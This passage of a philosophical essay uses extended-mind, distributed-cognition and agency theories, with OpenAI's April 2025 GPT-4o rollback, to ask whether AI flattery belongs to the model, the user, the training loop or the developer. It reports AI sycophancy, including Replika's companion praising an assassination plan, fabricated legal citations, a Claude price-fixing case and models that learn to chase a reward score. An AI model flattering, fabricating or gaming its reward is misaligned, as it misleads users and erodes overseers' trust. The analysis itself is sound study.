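Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument from thinking to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he hears about the exhibition, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook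 does for him what memory does for her. A twin with the same brain as Otto but with "51st Street" in his notebook would walk to 51st Street.

Four features make the notebook a good candidate for part of Otto's memory:

- **Constant use:** Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- **Easy access:** he can get at the information without difficulty.
- **Automatic endorsement:** he accepts what he reads there without stopping to question it.
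- **Past endorsement:** he consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, since a person might acquire a belief without noticing. In 1998 they thought the Internet would usually fail to meet their criteria, except for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting. Many more people fit that description today. Whether an AI assistant meets the criteria may depend on what the user asks it for.

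| Feature | Otto's notebook | An assistant recalling a plan the user saved | An assistant's opinion of a new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | If the user rarely plans without it | If the user rarely decides without it |
| Easy access | Yes | Yes, while the service works | Yes, while the service works |
| Automatic endorsement | Yes | Usually | Only if the user is trusting |
| Past endorsement | Yes | Yes | No, because the opinion is new |

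The argument is therefore strongest for stored information and weakest for fresh judgments, where flattery occurs. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) proposes a separate category for generative AI, between extension and intention, using drawing and writing as examples. A writer may accept a suggested sentence as what she meant to say, even though she had not thought of it.

Even if a user adopted the assistant's opinion that her plan is good, she would not thereby acquire the assistant's tendency to tell people such things.

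### Distributed cognition

Otto is still at the center of his extended mind. In *Cognition in the Wild*, Hutchins (1995) instead takes a whole group as his unit of study, the navigation team on a US Navy ship. Near land, the team has to work out the ship's position again and again. Sailors on each side of the ship sight landmarks through telescopes and read off their directions. Others pass on the numbers, write them down and draw the corresponding lines on a chart, which cross at the ship's position.

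No one member does all of this. The sailor outside sees the lighthouse, and someone else, who need not see it, draws on the chart. Hutchins describes the work as a computation that passes through several media, from an angle in a telescope to a spoken number to a pencil line. He argues that a group's cognitive properties can be impossible to predict from its members' properties, because they also depend on how the group organizes its work. When he simulated groups of communicating neural networks, more communication did not always help.

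A user and a flattering assistant can have a group property of this sort. Suppose the assistant praises 98% of plans, whether they are good or bad. A user thinks her plan has a 50% chance of being good. She also believes, wrongly, that the assistant praises 90% of good plans and only 30% of bad ones. On those assumptions, praise should triple the odds that the plan is good:

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 3, \qquad \text{so her confidence rises to } \frac{3}{3+1} = 75\%$$

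She has learned nothing from the praise, since a bad plan would have received it too. If she had known about the flattery, she would have stayed at 50%. If the assistant had been as selective as she thought, 75% would have been correct. The pair's tendency to overrate her plans therefore depends on both of them, and it is a different disposition from the assistant's tendency to flatter.

Hutchins and Clark disagree about what organizes a larger system. According to *Socially distributed cognitive agency* (Kiverstein and Newsome, 2012), Clark thinks that extended cognition always centers on a living organism, while Hutchins wants more attention to the cultural practices that shape how people think. Hutchins (2013) hopes that the two approaches are complementary, and treats the extended mind as a way to study distributed systems within a certain range of sizes and timescales. On this view,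 a ten-minute conversation and a months-long training loop could need to be studied differently.

People and machines can share a cognitive task without sharing agency. In *Computation and Agency in Scientific Cognition*, Giere (2003) uses the example of the Hubble Space Telescope. Astronomers could not produce their results without the telescope, the computers that process its data and one another, so he calls the whole arrangement a distributed cognitive system. But he sees no need to attribute to it a mind, consciousness or knowledge beyond what the people collectively have, and he says the agency involved "remains simply human agency". In *The Problem of Agency in Scientific Distributed Cognitive Systems*, he says we can understand why such systems matter while reserving agency for their human members.

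The philosopher Krist Vaesen objected that if only individual people have cognitive states, those people are no longer parts of a distributed cognitive system. Giere replied in *Distributed Cognition as Human Centered although not Human Bound*, where he rejects the parity principle and holds that people are at the center of a process that also includes their instruments.

An AI assistant is a harder case for Giere than a telescope such as Hubble, because an assistant can change its approach when a step fails and so may count as an agent itself. Still, Giere's caution about treating the whole system as an agent also applies to AI. If a user and an assistant each have goals, we need a further reason to add a third agent made up of both. A good reason would be a goal that neither has alone, or a response to events that neither could produce alone.

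### Which partner is at the center

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask whether a language model, like Otto, can have an extended mind. They built a system called Digital Andy from 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words. When someone asks a question, an app finds the passages closest to it in meaning and puts them into the prompt of an OpenAI model, which answers in Clark's manner. The stored passages resemble Otto's notebook because they affect the answer without changing the network's weights.

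The comparison has two problems. The first is that the model may be able to answer without the notebook. When the researchers asked the plain model "Who is Otto?", it described the Germanic origins of the name. But when they told it to impersonate Clark, it identified Otto correctly without any retrieved passages, presumably because its training data included discussions of Clark's work. Smart and colleagues do not think this duplication matters in itself. Someone who can multiply in her head still extends her thinking when she uses pen and paper, as long as she actually relies on the paper.

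The other problem is that Otto opens his own notebook, whereas the app fetches the passages for Digital Andy. The app also takes the question, calls the model and receives the answer, so the model could equally be called part of the app's extended process. For this reason Smart and colleagues conclude that Digital Andy probably does not qualify as an extended system, though they note that this is the lead author's view and not all of them share it. A model that controls when it searches for information would avoid the problem.

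The same test gives different results for different kinds of human-AI work. When a user asks an assistant for an opinion, she starts the process and uses the answer, so the assistant looks like part of her thinking. When an AI agent works through a long task and asks a person to settle one doubtful point, the person looks like a resource for the agent. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* considers this reverse case, in which people extend a machine's cognition. The raters in a training loop are in a similar position, since they supply judgments that the training process cannot produce itself.

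In *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), Maud van Lier treats the user and the language model as one collaborative agent, in which both contribute and the user supervises. Van Lier reasons that the model writes nothing without a prompt, and may write nothing useful without a good prompt and some correction. The idea of collaborative agency is borrowed from Sven Nyholm's work on automated cars and weapons.

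This view describes someone revising a letter with a chatbot fairly well, but it fits less well with the simulated business in which Claude decided on its own to fix prices. As assistants do more between instructions, the user may contribute little to the collaboration beyond the request.

### Delusions that a user and a chatbot sustain together

In *Hallucinating with AI*, Osler (2025) makes the best case for the view that one user and one chatbot form a joint system. Osler adopts Richard Heersmink's scale of integration rather than looking for a sharp line between tools that are part of a person's thinking and tools that are not. On this scale, a tool is more closely integrated with its user the more accessible, durable, trusted and personalized it is, the more information flows between them, and the more it changes how the user thinks. A map of a city that someone is visiting for a few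 days scores low, and Otto's notebook scores high.

Osler's "LLM-Otto" relies on a chatbot's record of past conversations to remember his favorite places in New York. One day the chatbot includes a "Yankee Museum for Contemporary Art", which does not exist. It might even generate a picture of him there. LLM-Otto then seems to remember a place he has never visited. For Osler, the chatbot's mistake has become part of a process of remembering that spans both LLM-Otto and the chatbot.

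In a real case Osler discusses, the false beliefs came from the user. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had spent weeks talking to "Sarai", a companion on the chatbot service Replika. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, it said it was impressed, and it called his plan "very wise". Clinicians later judged that he was suffering from psychosis.

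Osler argues that Chail could use Sarai as he might have used a journal, to develop and store his plans, and that Sarai also responded as a companion would, and so seemed to confirm his picture of the world. A human friend might have looked alarmed or asked awkward questions.

The conversations could well have helped Chail's delusion grow, though nobody can know what he would have done without them. It is harder to conclude that he and Sarai were one agent with the goal of killing the Queen. Sarai tended to affirm what he said and would probably have responded just as warmly if he had dropped the plan, so Chail would have had to sustain the goal himself. The delusion may have belonged to the pair, in Osler's sense, while the goal was Chail's alone.

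### Whether a disposition includes its context

*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) argues more generally that intelligence belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, language and other agents. It defines intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, so the argument applies directly to dispositions.

Their model is a simple electrical system made of a battery, a wire and a socket. If someone screws in a bulb, it lights. The battery alone can produce current, but no single part or pair of parts can light a bulb. Only the complete system has the disposition to light bulbs.

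Barack and Jaegle turn this into a test. They say that if a system has a disposition to respond in some way to a stimulus, then it would respond in that way if the stimulus occurred. If something in the system's own makeup always prevents the response, the system would not respond, so it cannot have the disposition. Either there is no such disposition, or we have drawn the system's boundary in the wrong place.

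Barack and Jaegle then apply the test to agents. An agent that does well in a setting that suits it often does badly elsewhere, and some agents do better than others in the same setting. They conclude that the ability to succeed belongs to the agent and the setting together.

The fact that performance varies is not enough to establish this conclusion. Barack and Jaegle grant that a fragile glass wrapped in soft packing is still fragile, even though it does not break when it falls. The packing only hides the fragility, and an unsuitable setting might likewise hide an agent's ability. One therefore has to check in each case whether the setting supplied a missing part or removed an obstacle.

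Their example is still useful for flattery because it separates the system's three parts, including the socket, from the bulb that someone adds to set the system off. A user can resemble either the bulb or the socket, depending on which tendency is being explained. Researchers routinely measure flattery with written prompts and simulated users, and the models flatter them with no human user present, so a user who asks for an opinion is like the bulb. She is more like the socket when the tendency is to overrate her plan, because someone has to hold the inflated belief.

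### The whole loop and the GPT-4o update

One user and one assistant form a small system that lasts for one conversation or a series of them. Users, a developer and successive models form a much larger system, which is a more promising candidate for an agent in its own right because it can change the model's weights, which a single conversation does not change. In April 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o, the model most people were using in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what happened.

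OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The new one combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in testing, including changes to how the model used memory, newer data and users' feedback. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people gave ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

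A modest change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores plain answers 0.3 higher than flattering ones, while users' ratings score flattering answers 0.5 higher. If the main signal has three quarters of the weight, plain answers come out ahead:

$$0.75 \times 0.3 - 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.1$$

If the two signals have equal weight, flattering answers lead by the same amount:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.1$$

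With the training formula used earlier and $\beta = 0.1$, a model that began at even odds would go from flattering in 27% of its answers to 73%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published the real ones. In this example, a change in the developer's weighting is enough to cause the shift without any user changing her mind.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery. The company gave the users' positive response more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update.

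The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version praised people too readily, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI watched the early feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night, staff reduced the problem without retraining the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

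OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery and said it would treat problems of personality and behavior as reasons to block a release.

The episode fits the idea of a distributed system well in one respect, which is that nobody seems to have wanted what happened. OpenAI had instructed the model in its written guidelines not to flatter, and a user who clicked a thumbs-up was rating one answer, with no say in how the company would combine that rating with millions of others. The disposition to turn those clicks into a general habit belonged to the whole loop of ratings, weighting and training, much as the ability to fix a ship's position belongs to the navigation team.

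The withdrawal looks different, since it was a response to the flattery's effects. But OpenAI's employees noticed the problem, discussed it and restored the old version, and Giere could say that their agency explains the withdrawal without appeal to a larger agent. Someone who thinks the loop itself has goals could answer that the loop was pursuing lasting user satisfaction and had corrected a mistaken shortcut.

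Telling these explanations apart would require a case in which users stayed satisfied with flattery for years. A loop that aimed at satisfaction would keep the flattery, whereas employees who followed their own guidelines would remove it. The April episode ended within days, so it is not evidence for either explanation over the other. Information about the cause also comes from the company, which described its explanation as an early assessment.

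### Users who check and assistants with other aims

A joint system of one user and one assistant depends heavily on trust, and many users do not trust their assistants. Osler mentions a New York attorney who used ChatGPT for legal research in *Mata v. Avianca* and filed a brief containing citations that ChatGPT had made up. The attorney had relied on ChatGPT much as Otto relies on his notebook. A colleague who looked up every citation would have treated it as an unreliable informant. On Clark and Chalmers's test, the attorney's thinking might have extended into ChatGPT, but the colleague's would not have.

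A theory of belief can accept this, since Clark and Chalmers expect the notion to apply less clearly as the four features fall away. It is harder to accept for anyone who attributes flattery to the human and the AI together. The assistant praises both the trusting user's plan and the skeptical user's plan. If the skeptic ignores the praise, she prevents the pair from overrating her plan, but the assistant has still flattered her.

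Assistants can also work against their users. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Keeling, Gabriel and colleagues argue that this makes them different from notebooks. They define an assistant as an artificial agent that plans and carries out actions for a user, in line with the user's expectations. Someone who asks for a dinner reservation may leave the assistant to check the calendar, search for restaurants and fill in the booking form. An assistant may supply memory or planning that the user lacks, but the chapter denies that it is *merely* part of the user's extended mind, because it is a unified agent with enough autonomy to act in ways that the user, the developer or society did not want.

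People's bad habits are still their own even when they conflict with their better judgment, so conflict alone does not prove that user and assistant are separate. The stronger reason for separating them is that another party controls the assistant, whereas no manufacturer can rewrite Otto's notebook. Osler borrows an example from Robert Clowes, whose "Cloud-Otto" keeps a list of favorite places in an app. The company changes its free service so that the app shows him a general top ten instead, and he goes on trusting it without knowing about the change. Something similar happened to ChatGPT's users in April 2025, when an assistant they relied on for advice became more flattering within two days.

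Noller (2025), in *4E cognition and the coevolution of human–AI interaction*, argues that language models can nevertheless help constitute human thought and action, not just influence them from outside. Noller also discusses critics who think theories of extended cognition have been too optimistic about technology. Jesper Aagaard points to people who act against their better judgment because a device draws them in. Haraldsen argues that older aids to thinking, such as memory techniques, served their users' goals, while many digital products serve a company's interests and harm the user's. New Scientist reports that Clark is also concerned that people who extend their minds with generative AI are vulnerable if the service becomes unavailable.

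Clark and Chalmers allow that one person's mind could extend to include part of another's. They suggest that a waiter at a favorite restaurant might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about which meals she likes best, because she trusts him and relies on him for this one purpose. The waiter's hope for a good tip would still be his alone. Similarly, an AI assistant's record of a user's plans could be part of the user's memory, while its tendency to praise those plans remained its own.

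## The view that the agent is the training process or the people who run it

If users came to hate flattery, a frozen model would keep flattering them, while the loop that trained it would respond to their new ratings. By the definition of an agent used here, the loop therefore looks like the agent and the model like something it made.

This view combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first is that the optimization process, the program that scores a model's answers and adjusts its weights, is an agent. The second is that the company running the program is an agent and that the model carries out the company's goals. An optimizer would still adjust weights to raise a score if nobody were supervising it, and a company would still have goals if its staff wrote all its software by hand.

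### A test for agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the formal case for the first claim. Its definition of an agent matches the one used here, but specifies that the system's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions, must change when the consequences of its actions change. A firm that sets a price to maximize profit would set a different price if its customers became more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

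Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It moves in the chosen direction with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise in the left-hand one. A mouse that chooses right can get the cheese by moving right when the cheese is there, or by slipping left when the cheese is on the left:

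$$P(\text{cheese} \mid \text{right}) = pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time and going left gets it 30% of the time, so the mouse should go right. If an experimenter then changes $q$ to 0.1, the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse with the frozen rule "go right" then gets the cheese only 30% of the time, while a mouse that can retrain switches to going left and gets it 70% of the time.

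| Change to the world | Frozen "go right" rule | Retrained mouse |
|---|---|---|
| None ($p = 0.75$, $q = 0.9$) | 0.70 | 0.70, going right |
| The cheese moves ($q = 0.1$) | 0.30 | 0.70, going left |
| The ice reverses most steps ($p = 0.25$) | 0.30 | 0.70, going left |
| Both changes together | 0.70 | 0.70, going right |

In the first and last rows, the two mice behave identically and do equally well. Someone who watched only those cases could not tell which mouse was adapting and which was lucky, like the rock. To tell them apart, an observer would have to change the consequences of a mouse's choice and check whether the choice changes too.

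To make this precise, Kenton and colleagues use two layers of variables. The ordinary variables describe which way the mouse chooses to go on one occasion, where it ends up and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that ordinary variable depends on the others. The mechanism behind the mouse's position is the slipperiness $p$, the one behind its success is the cheese's usual location $q$, and the one behind its choice is its decision rule. If changing $q$ while holding $p$ fixed changes the decision rule, there is an arrow from $q$ to the rule. In an ordinary causal diagram, the mouse's choice affects whether it gets the cheese. This arrow runs the other way, from the consequences of choosing to how the mouse chooses.

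An experimenter makes a *pre-policy intervention* before the mouse has settled on its rule, so the mouse can take the change into account, and a *post-policy intervention* when it is too late for the mouse to do so. If the mouse plays the game thousands of times and learns only between games, moving the cheese permanently is a pre-policy intervention, while moving it once, after the learning has finished, is a post-policy one. Only pre-policy interventions can reveal an agent, because even an excellent learner fails to adapt to post-policy ones.

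The same method distinguishes an agent's goals from its means of reaching them. If the experimenter delivered cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ended up, the mouse would stop adjusting its rule to the ice. This would show that it cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese.

### Frozen policies and the processes that make them

Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat whose heater someone has rewired to cool the room. The thermostat keeps switching the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the system made up of the thermostat and the process that created it adapts and counts as an agent.

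Kenton and colleagues reach the same verdict on reinforcement learning. Most trained policies would change course only if someone retrained them in a different environment, so the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy generally does not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. But that process may be only a cause of what a model does now, not part of the system that does it.

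The thermostat's design changes because a person notices the rewired heater, but in reinforcement learning a program can make the change without anyone noticing. This difference matters to who the agent is. How much the program can do without people depends on where its scores come from. InstructGPT's scores came from a reward model that OpenAI had already trained.

Suppose raters favor flattery in 60% of comparisons, as in the earlier worked example, and their tastes reverse just after the developer has fitted the reward model. The reward model still scores flattery 0.405 higher, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the optimizer still turns a model that started at even odds into one that flatters 98% of the time. If staff collect new comparisons and refit the reward model, the gap becomes −0.405 and the same optimizer produces a model that flatters about 2% of the time. By itself, the optimizer can adapt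 to changes in the scores, but adapting to changes in what people like requires a larger system that includes the raters and whoever decides to consult them again.

*Discovering Agents* gives another example, which shows a less comfortable consequence of including people in the loop. A system that recommends content may push users toward extreme opinions if extreme users click more predictably. Other researchers had proposed rewarding such a system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks, so that it would have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past users' behavior, a change in how recommendations affect people's opinions will change the predicted clicks, and therefore the system's policy. By their test, the system is then influencing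 people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

A reward model fitted to users' ratings plays the same role as the click predictor. If months of praise from an AI system make users fonder of praise, their later ratings will reflect that, and the next round of training will reward praise more. This loop could strengthen users' taste for flattery even if no employee intended it and no single frozen model could do it.

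### Adapting without retraining

Kenton and colleagues consider people clear cases of agents, partly because it is easy to tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. It is now easy to tell a language model this too. A user can write that she is about to put her savings into a business, that praise has misled her before and that she needs to hear what is wrong with the plan. The model can respond by criticizing the plan, with no change to its weights. If a person who adapts after hearing such news is an agent, it is hard to see why a model that does the same isn't.

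Three of the six people who wrote *Discovering Agents* have since accepted something close to this. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) borrows a ranking from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which some creatures adapt only by evolution, some by experience, some by planning and some by learning from others. It puts language models on the highest level, learning from others, because people can teach them things in the prompt and they learn much from human writing during training. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) starts from Kenton and colleagues' definition and still excludes the thermostat, but it too concludes that language models adapt, using the conversation so far, while their internal parameters stay the same.

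A defender of the original verdict can reply that the model's policy has not changed. A policy is a rule that connects inputs to actions, and the model has received a different input. A thermostat also behaves differently when the temperature drops, but that does not make it an agent.

This reply proves too much, because a person could also be described as a fixed rule that connects everything they have experienced to what they do next. Whether a change counts as a new policy or a new input depends partly on which variables the model includes. But the reply does expose a weakness in the test. A frozen mouse with the rule "go right, unless a sign says that the cheese has moved, in which case go left" would pass if the experimenter put up the sign, but fail if the experimenter reversed the ice instead. One successful adaptation is therefore weak evidence, and the test should cover the range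 of changes to which a system can adjust, including changes its makers never prepared it for.

Researchers have begun to measure this in language models. One difficulty is that a system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a model's actual result with the best result its abilities would allow:

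$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result with these abilities} - \text{random result}}$$

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, though every measurement was slightly off. Two random blocks make a tower of 15 centimeters on average, so a model that measures well enough to build 17-centimeter towers but builds 16-centimeter ones scores 0.5. Most of the eight models that Everitt and colleagues tested in spring 2025 scored below 1. They often took too few measurements, although they measured more carefully when the whole task was to estimate a height. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

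Those models are now several generations old. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) comes closer to the mouse test, because it changes the environment and checks whether the agent still pursues its goal. The agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, and with tasks that required it to reach an intermediate goal first, which is more than the mouse with the sign could do. But irrelevant features that looked like goals could affect its behavior, which suggests that it pursued its goal imperfectly.

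Adaptation can also outlast a conversation. *CauProphet* (2026) describes a language-model agent that records what it learns about causes and effects and uses it in later tasks, each of which begins with a fresh context. Knowledge from earlier tasks improved its later financial research. A flattering assistant with a similar record could learn that praise leaves its users worse off and become blunter with all of them without being retrained. The adapting system would then be the model together with its record, since the model alone would start each task unchanged.

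*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reserves agency for systems, such as a bacterium or a Venus flytrap, with a lasting internal state that their surroundings do not fully specify. The training setup and the text of the conversation fully specify a language model's state, so a user who controls the text can largely control what the model aims at. The paper suggests that agency may require learning through interaction with the physical world, and that such agency could reduce flattery because a user could not simply replace the model's objectives.

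That is a reason to want a stricter concept of agency, but it doesn't show that only the training process passes Kenton and colleagues' test. A system passes if its behavior would change with the consequences of that behavior, wherever the system's state came from. A current assistant can therefore be an agent within a conversation, while the loop that trains it is an agent over months. The assistant responds to what one user tells it. The training loop can discover from a million separate conversations that the public has grown tired of praise, which an ordinary frozen assistant cannot do.

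### What a capable policy must know

An agent that adapts to consequences needs some information about what its actions do. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if a policy is good at a wide enough range of long tasks, this information is in the finished policy and not only in the training process that tries things out and keeps what works, so the policy is more than a bundle of habits.

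Their theorem concerns a policy that receives a goal as part of its input. The goals are sequences of up to $n$ steps, or choices between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or else find an engineer and report the fault. The policy need not be perfect. For every goal in the range, its chance of success only has to be at least $1 - \delta$ times that of the best possible policy. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can observe what such a policy does with different goals can work out the probability $P$ that a given action in a given situation leads to a given result. Their estimate $\hat{P}$ satisfies

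$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose an action has its intended result 75% of the time, like the mouse's steps on the ice, and a policy has $\delta = 0.1$. If the policy can handle goals of 101 steps, the estimate is within about 6.5 percentage points of the truth. If it can handle goals of 1,001 steps, the estimate is within about 2 points.

The proof has an agent choose between two goals that cannot both be achieved. Suppose one goal is for a step to work at most 70 times in 100 tries, and the other is for it to work more than 70 times. A competent agent will pick the likelier goal. An observer can then move the threshold and use the point where the agent switches goals to work out how often the step works. The agent could not make these choices well unless its policy somehow contained this information.

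Richens and colleagues also tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still recovered the world's probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

The theorem weakens the view that a frozen policy is merely a leftover of training. A deployed system that can reach many distant goals contains a good deal of information about the consequences of its actions, whoever trained it. The result does not apply to a policy that pursues only immediate outcomes, such as that of a mouse with one step to take. Richens and colleagues prove separately that such a policy can be optimal without any of this information.

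But the theorem does not prove that a frozen policy passes the mouse test. It assumes a fully visible world whose probabilities never change, whereas the test is about what happens when they do. Telling the mouse that the cheese is on the left amounts to giving it a new goal, the left-hand square, and the theorem covers that kind of change. Reversing the ice changes the world itself, and a policy could contain a perfect model of the old ice and go on using it. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than handling new goals in a familiar one. They also do not claim that a policy uses its information to plan. And because the goal comes from outside, the theorem does not show whether the policy has any goals of its own.

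### Why the reward need not become the model's goal

If the optimizer is an agent, its goal is the score. It is tempting to infer that the trained model must want a high score too. To see why this doesn't follow, consider how reinforcement learning uses the score. In its simplest form, the program changes the weights $\theta$ after an answer $y$ according to

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; r(y)\,\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y)$$

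The last part of the formula, the gradient, is the direction in which to change the weights to make the answer more likely. The training program multiplies the gradient by the reward $r(y)$, which determines how far to move the weights in that direction. The model doesn't have to receive the reward as an input or represent it internally. The update reinforces whatever in the network produced the answer. The reward doesn't distinguish between different aims that would have produced the same answer.

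MacDermott and colleagues mention a flattering model that matches its answers to a user's political views. Such a model might have the goal of pleasing the user, or the goal of getting more reward. It might also have neither and simply have picked up a habit of agreeing. In training, where raters liked agreement, all three would have behaved alike and earned the same score. They come apart only when the user and the person grading the answers want different things, and the model can tell:

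| What training produced | User and grader both like praise | User wants criticism, grader likes praise | User likes praise, grader wants criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| A goal of pleasing the user | Praise | Criticism | Praise |
| A goal of scoring well | Praise | Praise | Criticism |
| A habit of praising, with no goal | Praise | Praise | Praise |

Training could produce any of these goals, including the goal of scoring well, depending on the network's starting point and the situations it is trained in. In experiments on goal misgeneralization, trained systems have competently pursued something other than what their trainers rewarded.

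By Kenton and colleagues' test, the optimizer's goal is to raise the score, not to please users. If a developer disconnected the score from users' reactions, the optimizer would immediately stop responding to those reactions, just as the mouse ignores the ice when cheese arrives at random. A model that had learned to please people might keep trying to please them. So even if the optimizer is an agent, the model may have learned a goal that the optimizer doesn't have.

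### The developer as a group agent

People at the developer choose the score that the optimizer optimizes, which suggests treating them and the optimizer as a single agent with one goal. Kenton and colleagues' procedure would encourage this, because it assigns all the decisions of a person and a robot to one agent when the two share exactly the same goal. They regard this result as an error caused by breaking an assumption of the method, and hope to correct it. A shared goal is not enough to make two agents one, so the claim that the people and the optimizer are a single agent needs a separate argument.

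The people who run an AI system's training may together count as an agent. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarizes three conditions for agency that Christian List and Philip Pettit set out in a 2011 book, none of which mentions brains. An agent needs states that represent how things are, such as beliefs, and states that motivate it, such as desires. It also needs the capacity to process both and act on them. An AI company plausibly meets these conditions, since it keeps test results and usage figures, has plans and written guidelines, and has staff who act on them.

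List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, uses an argument from science to defend taking the claim that a company wants to increase its profits literally, rather than as a way of saying that its managers want this. Economists explain the behavior of firms, and political scientists that of states, by treating them as agents with beliefs and goals, and their best theories can't do without this. If we have to attribute a property to something to explain its behavior, we have provisional grounds for thinking that it really has the property. List does not extend this to every collection of people, such as the pedestrians on a street, since nobody explains anything by treating them as an agent.

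A group can also hold a view that none of its members holds. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) gives the example of a court with three judges, but the same could happen at an AI company. Suppose the company releases a model only if it is safe, useful and affordable, and three reviewers vote on each requirement separately. The first reviewer thinks the model is unsafe, the second thinks it is not useful, and the third thinks it costs too much. Each requirement passes by two votes to one, so the company releases a model that every reviewer would have held back. Under its voting procedure, the company judges that the model should be released, although no one in the company holds that judgment. This is a problem for Giere's approach, which treats only the human members of a system as agents.

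List's three conditions are easier to meet than the mouse test. He remarks that one can interpret even a thermostat as meeting them, with the measured temperature as its belief and the target temperature as its desire. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, is stricter and requires flexibility, meaning that an agent must pursue its goals across varied circumstances. For Pettit, a sunflower that turns with the sun is not an agent, because it adjusts only to the sun's angle. Nor are strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child a group agent. They act together, but nothing about how they are organized determines what the group would have done with a life raft or on a crumbling cliff. A company has procedures for making new plans, and these usually do determine what it would do in different circumstances.

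OpenAI showed this kind of flexibility when it quickly withdrew its flattering April 2025 update. Its staff carried out the withdrawal, but they acted in their roles and under the company's authority, and other people in those roles might well have done the same.

### Who belongs to the group

The training pipeline involves more people than the company does. People outside the company write much of the text a model learns from, contractors rank answers, and other firms may supply data or the models that generate it. If the agent is the whole pipeline, all of these contributors must belong to one group.

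According to Pettit, people become members of a group agent only by going along with what it requires of them and accepting that others will play their parts, whereas ants serve their colony's ends mechanically. People don't have to go along gladly, so someone who takes a job because the alternative is starvation can still be a member. But members must at least foresee that what they do will contribute to the group's performance.

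Research staff who choose the data or decide on a release easily count as members of the group that makes the model. InstructGPT's contractors probably did too, since OpenAI's instructions must have made clear that they were helping to shape a model. Their disagreements with one another don't exclude them, because List allows for deep disagreement within a group agent. A worker who ranks answers through an intermediary, without knowing the client or the purpose of the rankings, is a doubtful case, even though they may influence the model as much as any other rater.

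An outside data supplier is better described as a second group agent that trades with the company. It knows that its data will help train a model, but it has its own managers, customers and plans, and it would sell the same data to a competitor. People who posted on the internet years before the company existed did not foresee that their posts would be used this way, and they are not members of the group. Users who click a thumbs-up are rating an answer, and many may not know what happens to the rating.

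Models now write training examples and grade answers, work that contractors used to do, but it is unclear whether a model can go along with a group's requirements in Pettit's sense or is just part of the group's equipment. Philosophers have started to ask whether AI systems could be members of group agents, which was a topic at the Institute for Ethics in AI's July 2025 conference in Oxford, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*.

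By this test, a developer is a group agent, but the pipeline as a whole is not. The pipeline extends well beyond the developer's own members, so a model can have dispositions from outside the group, such as flattery learned from another company's model. The developer may never have wanted or known about these dispositions.

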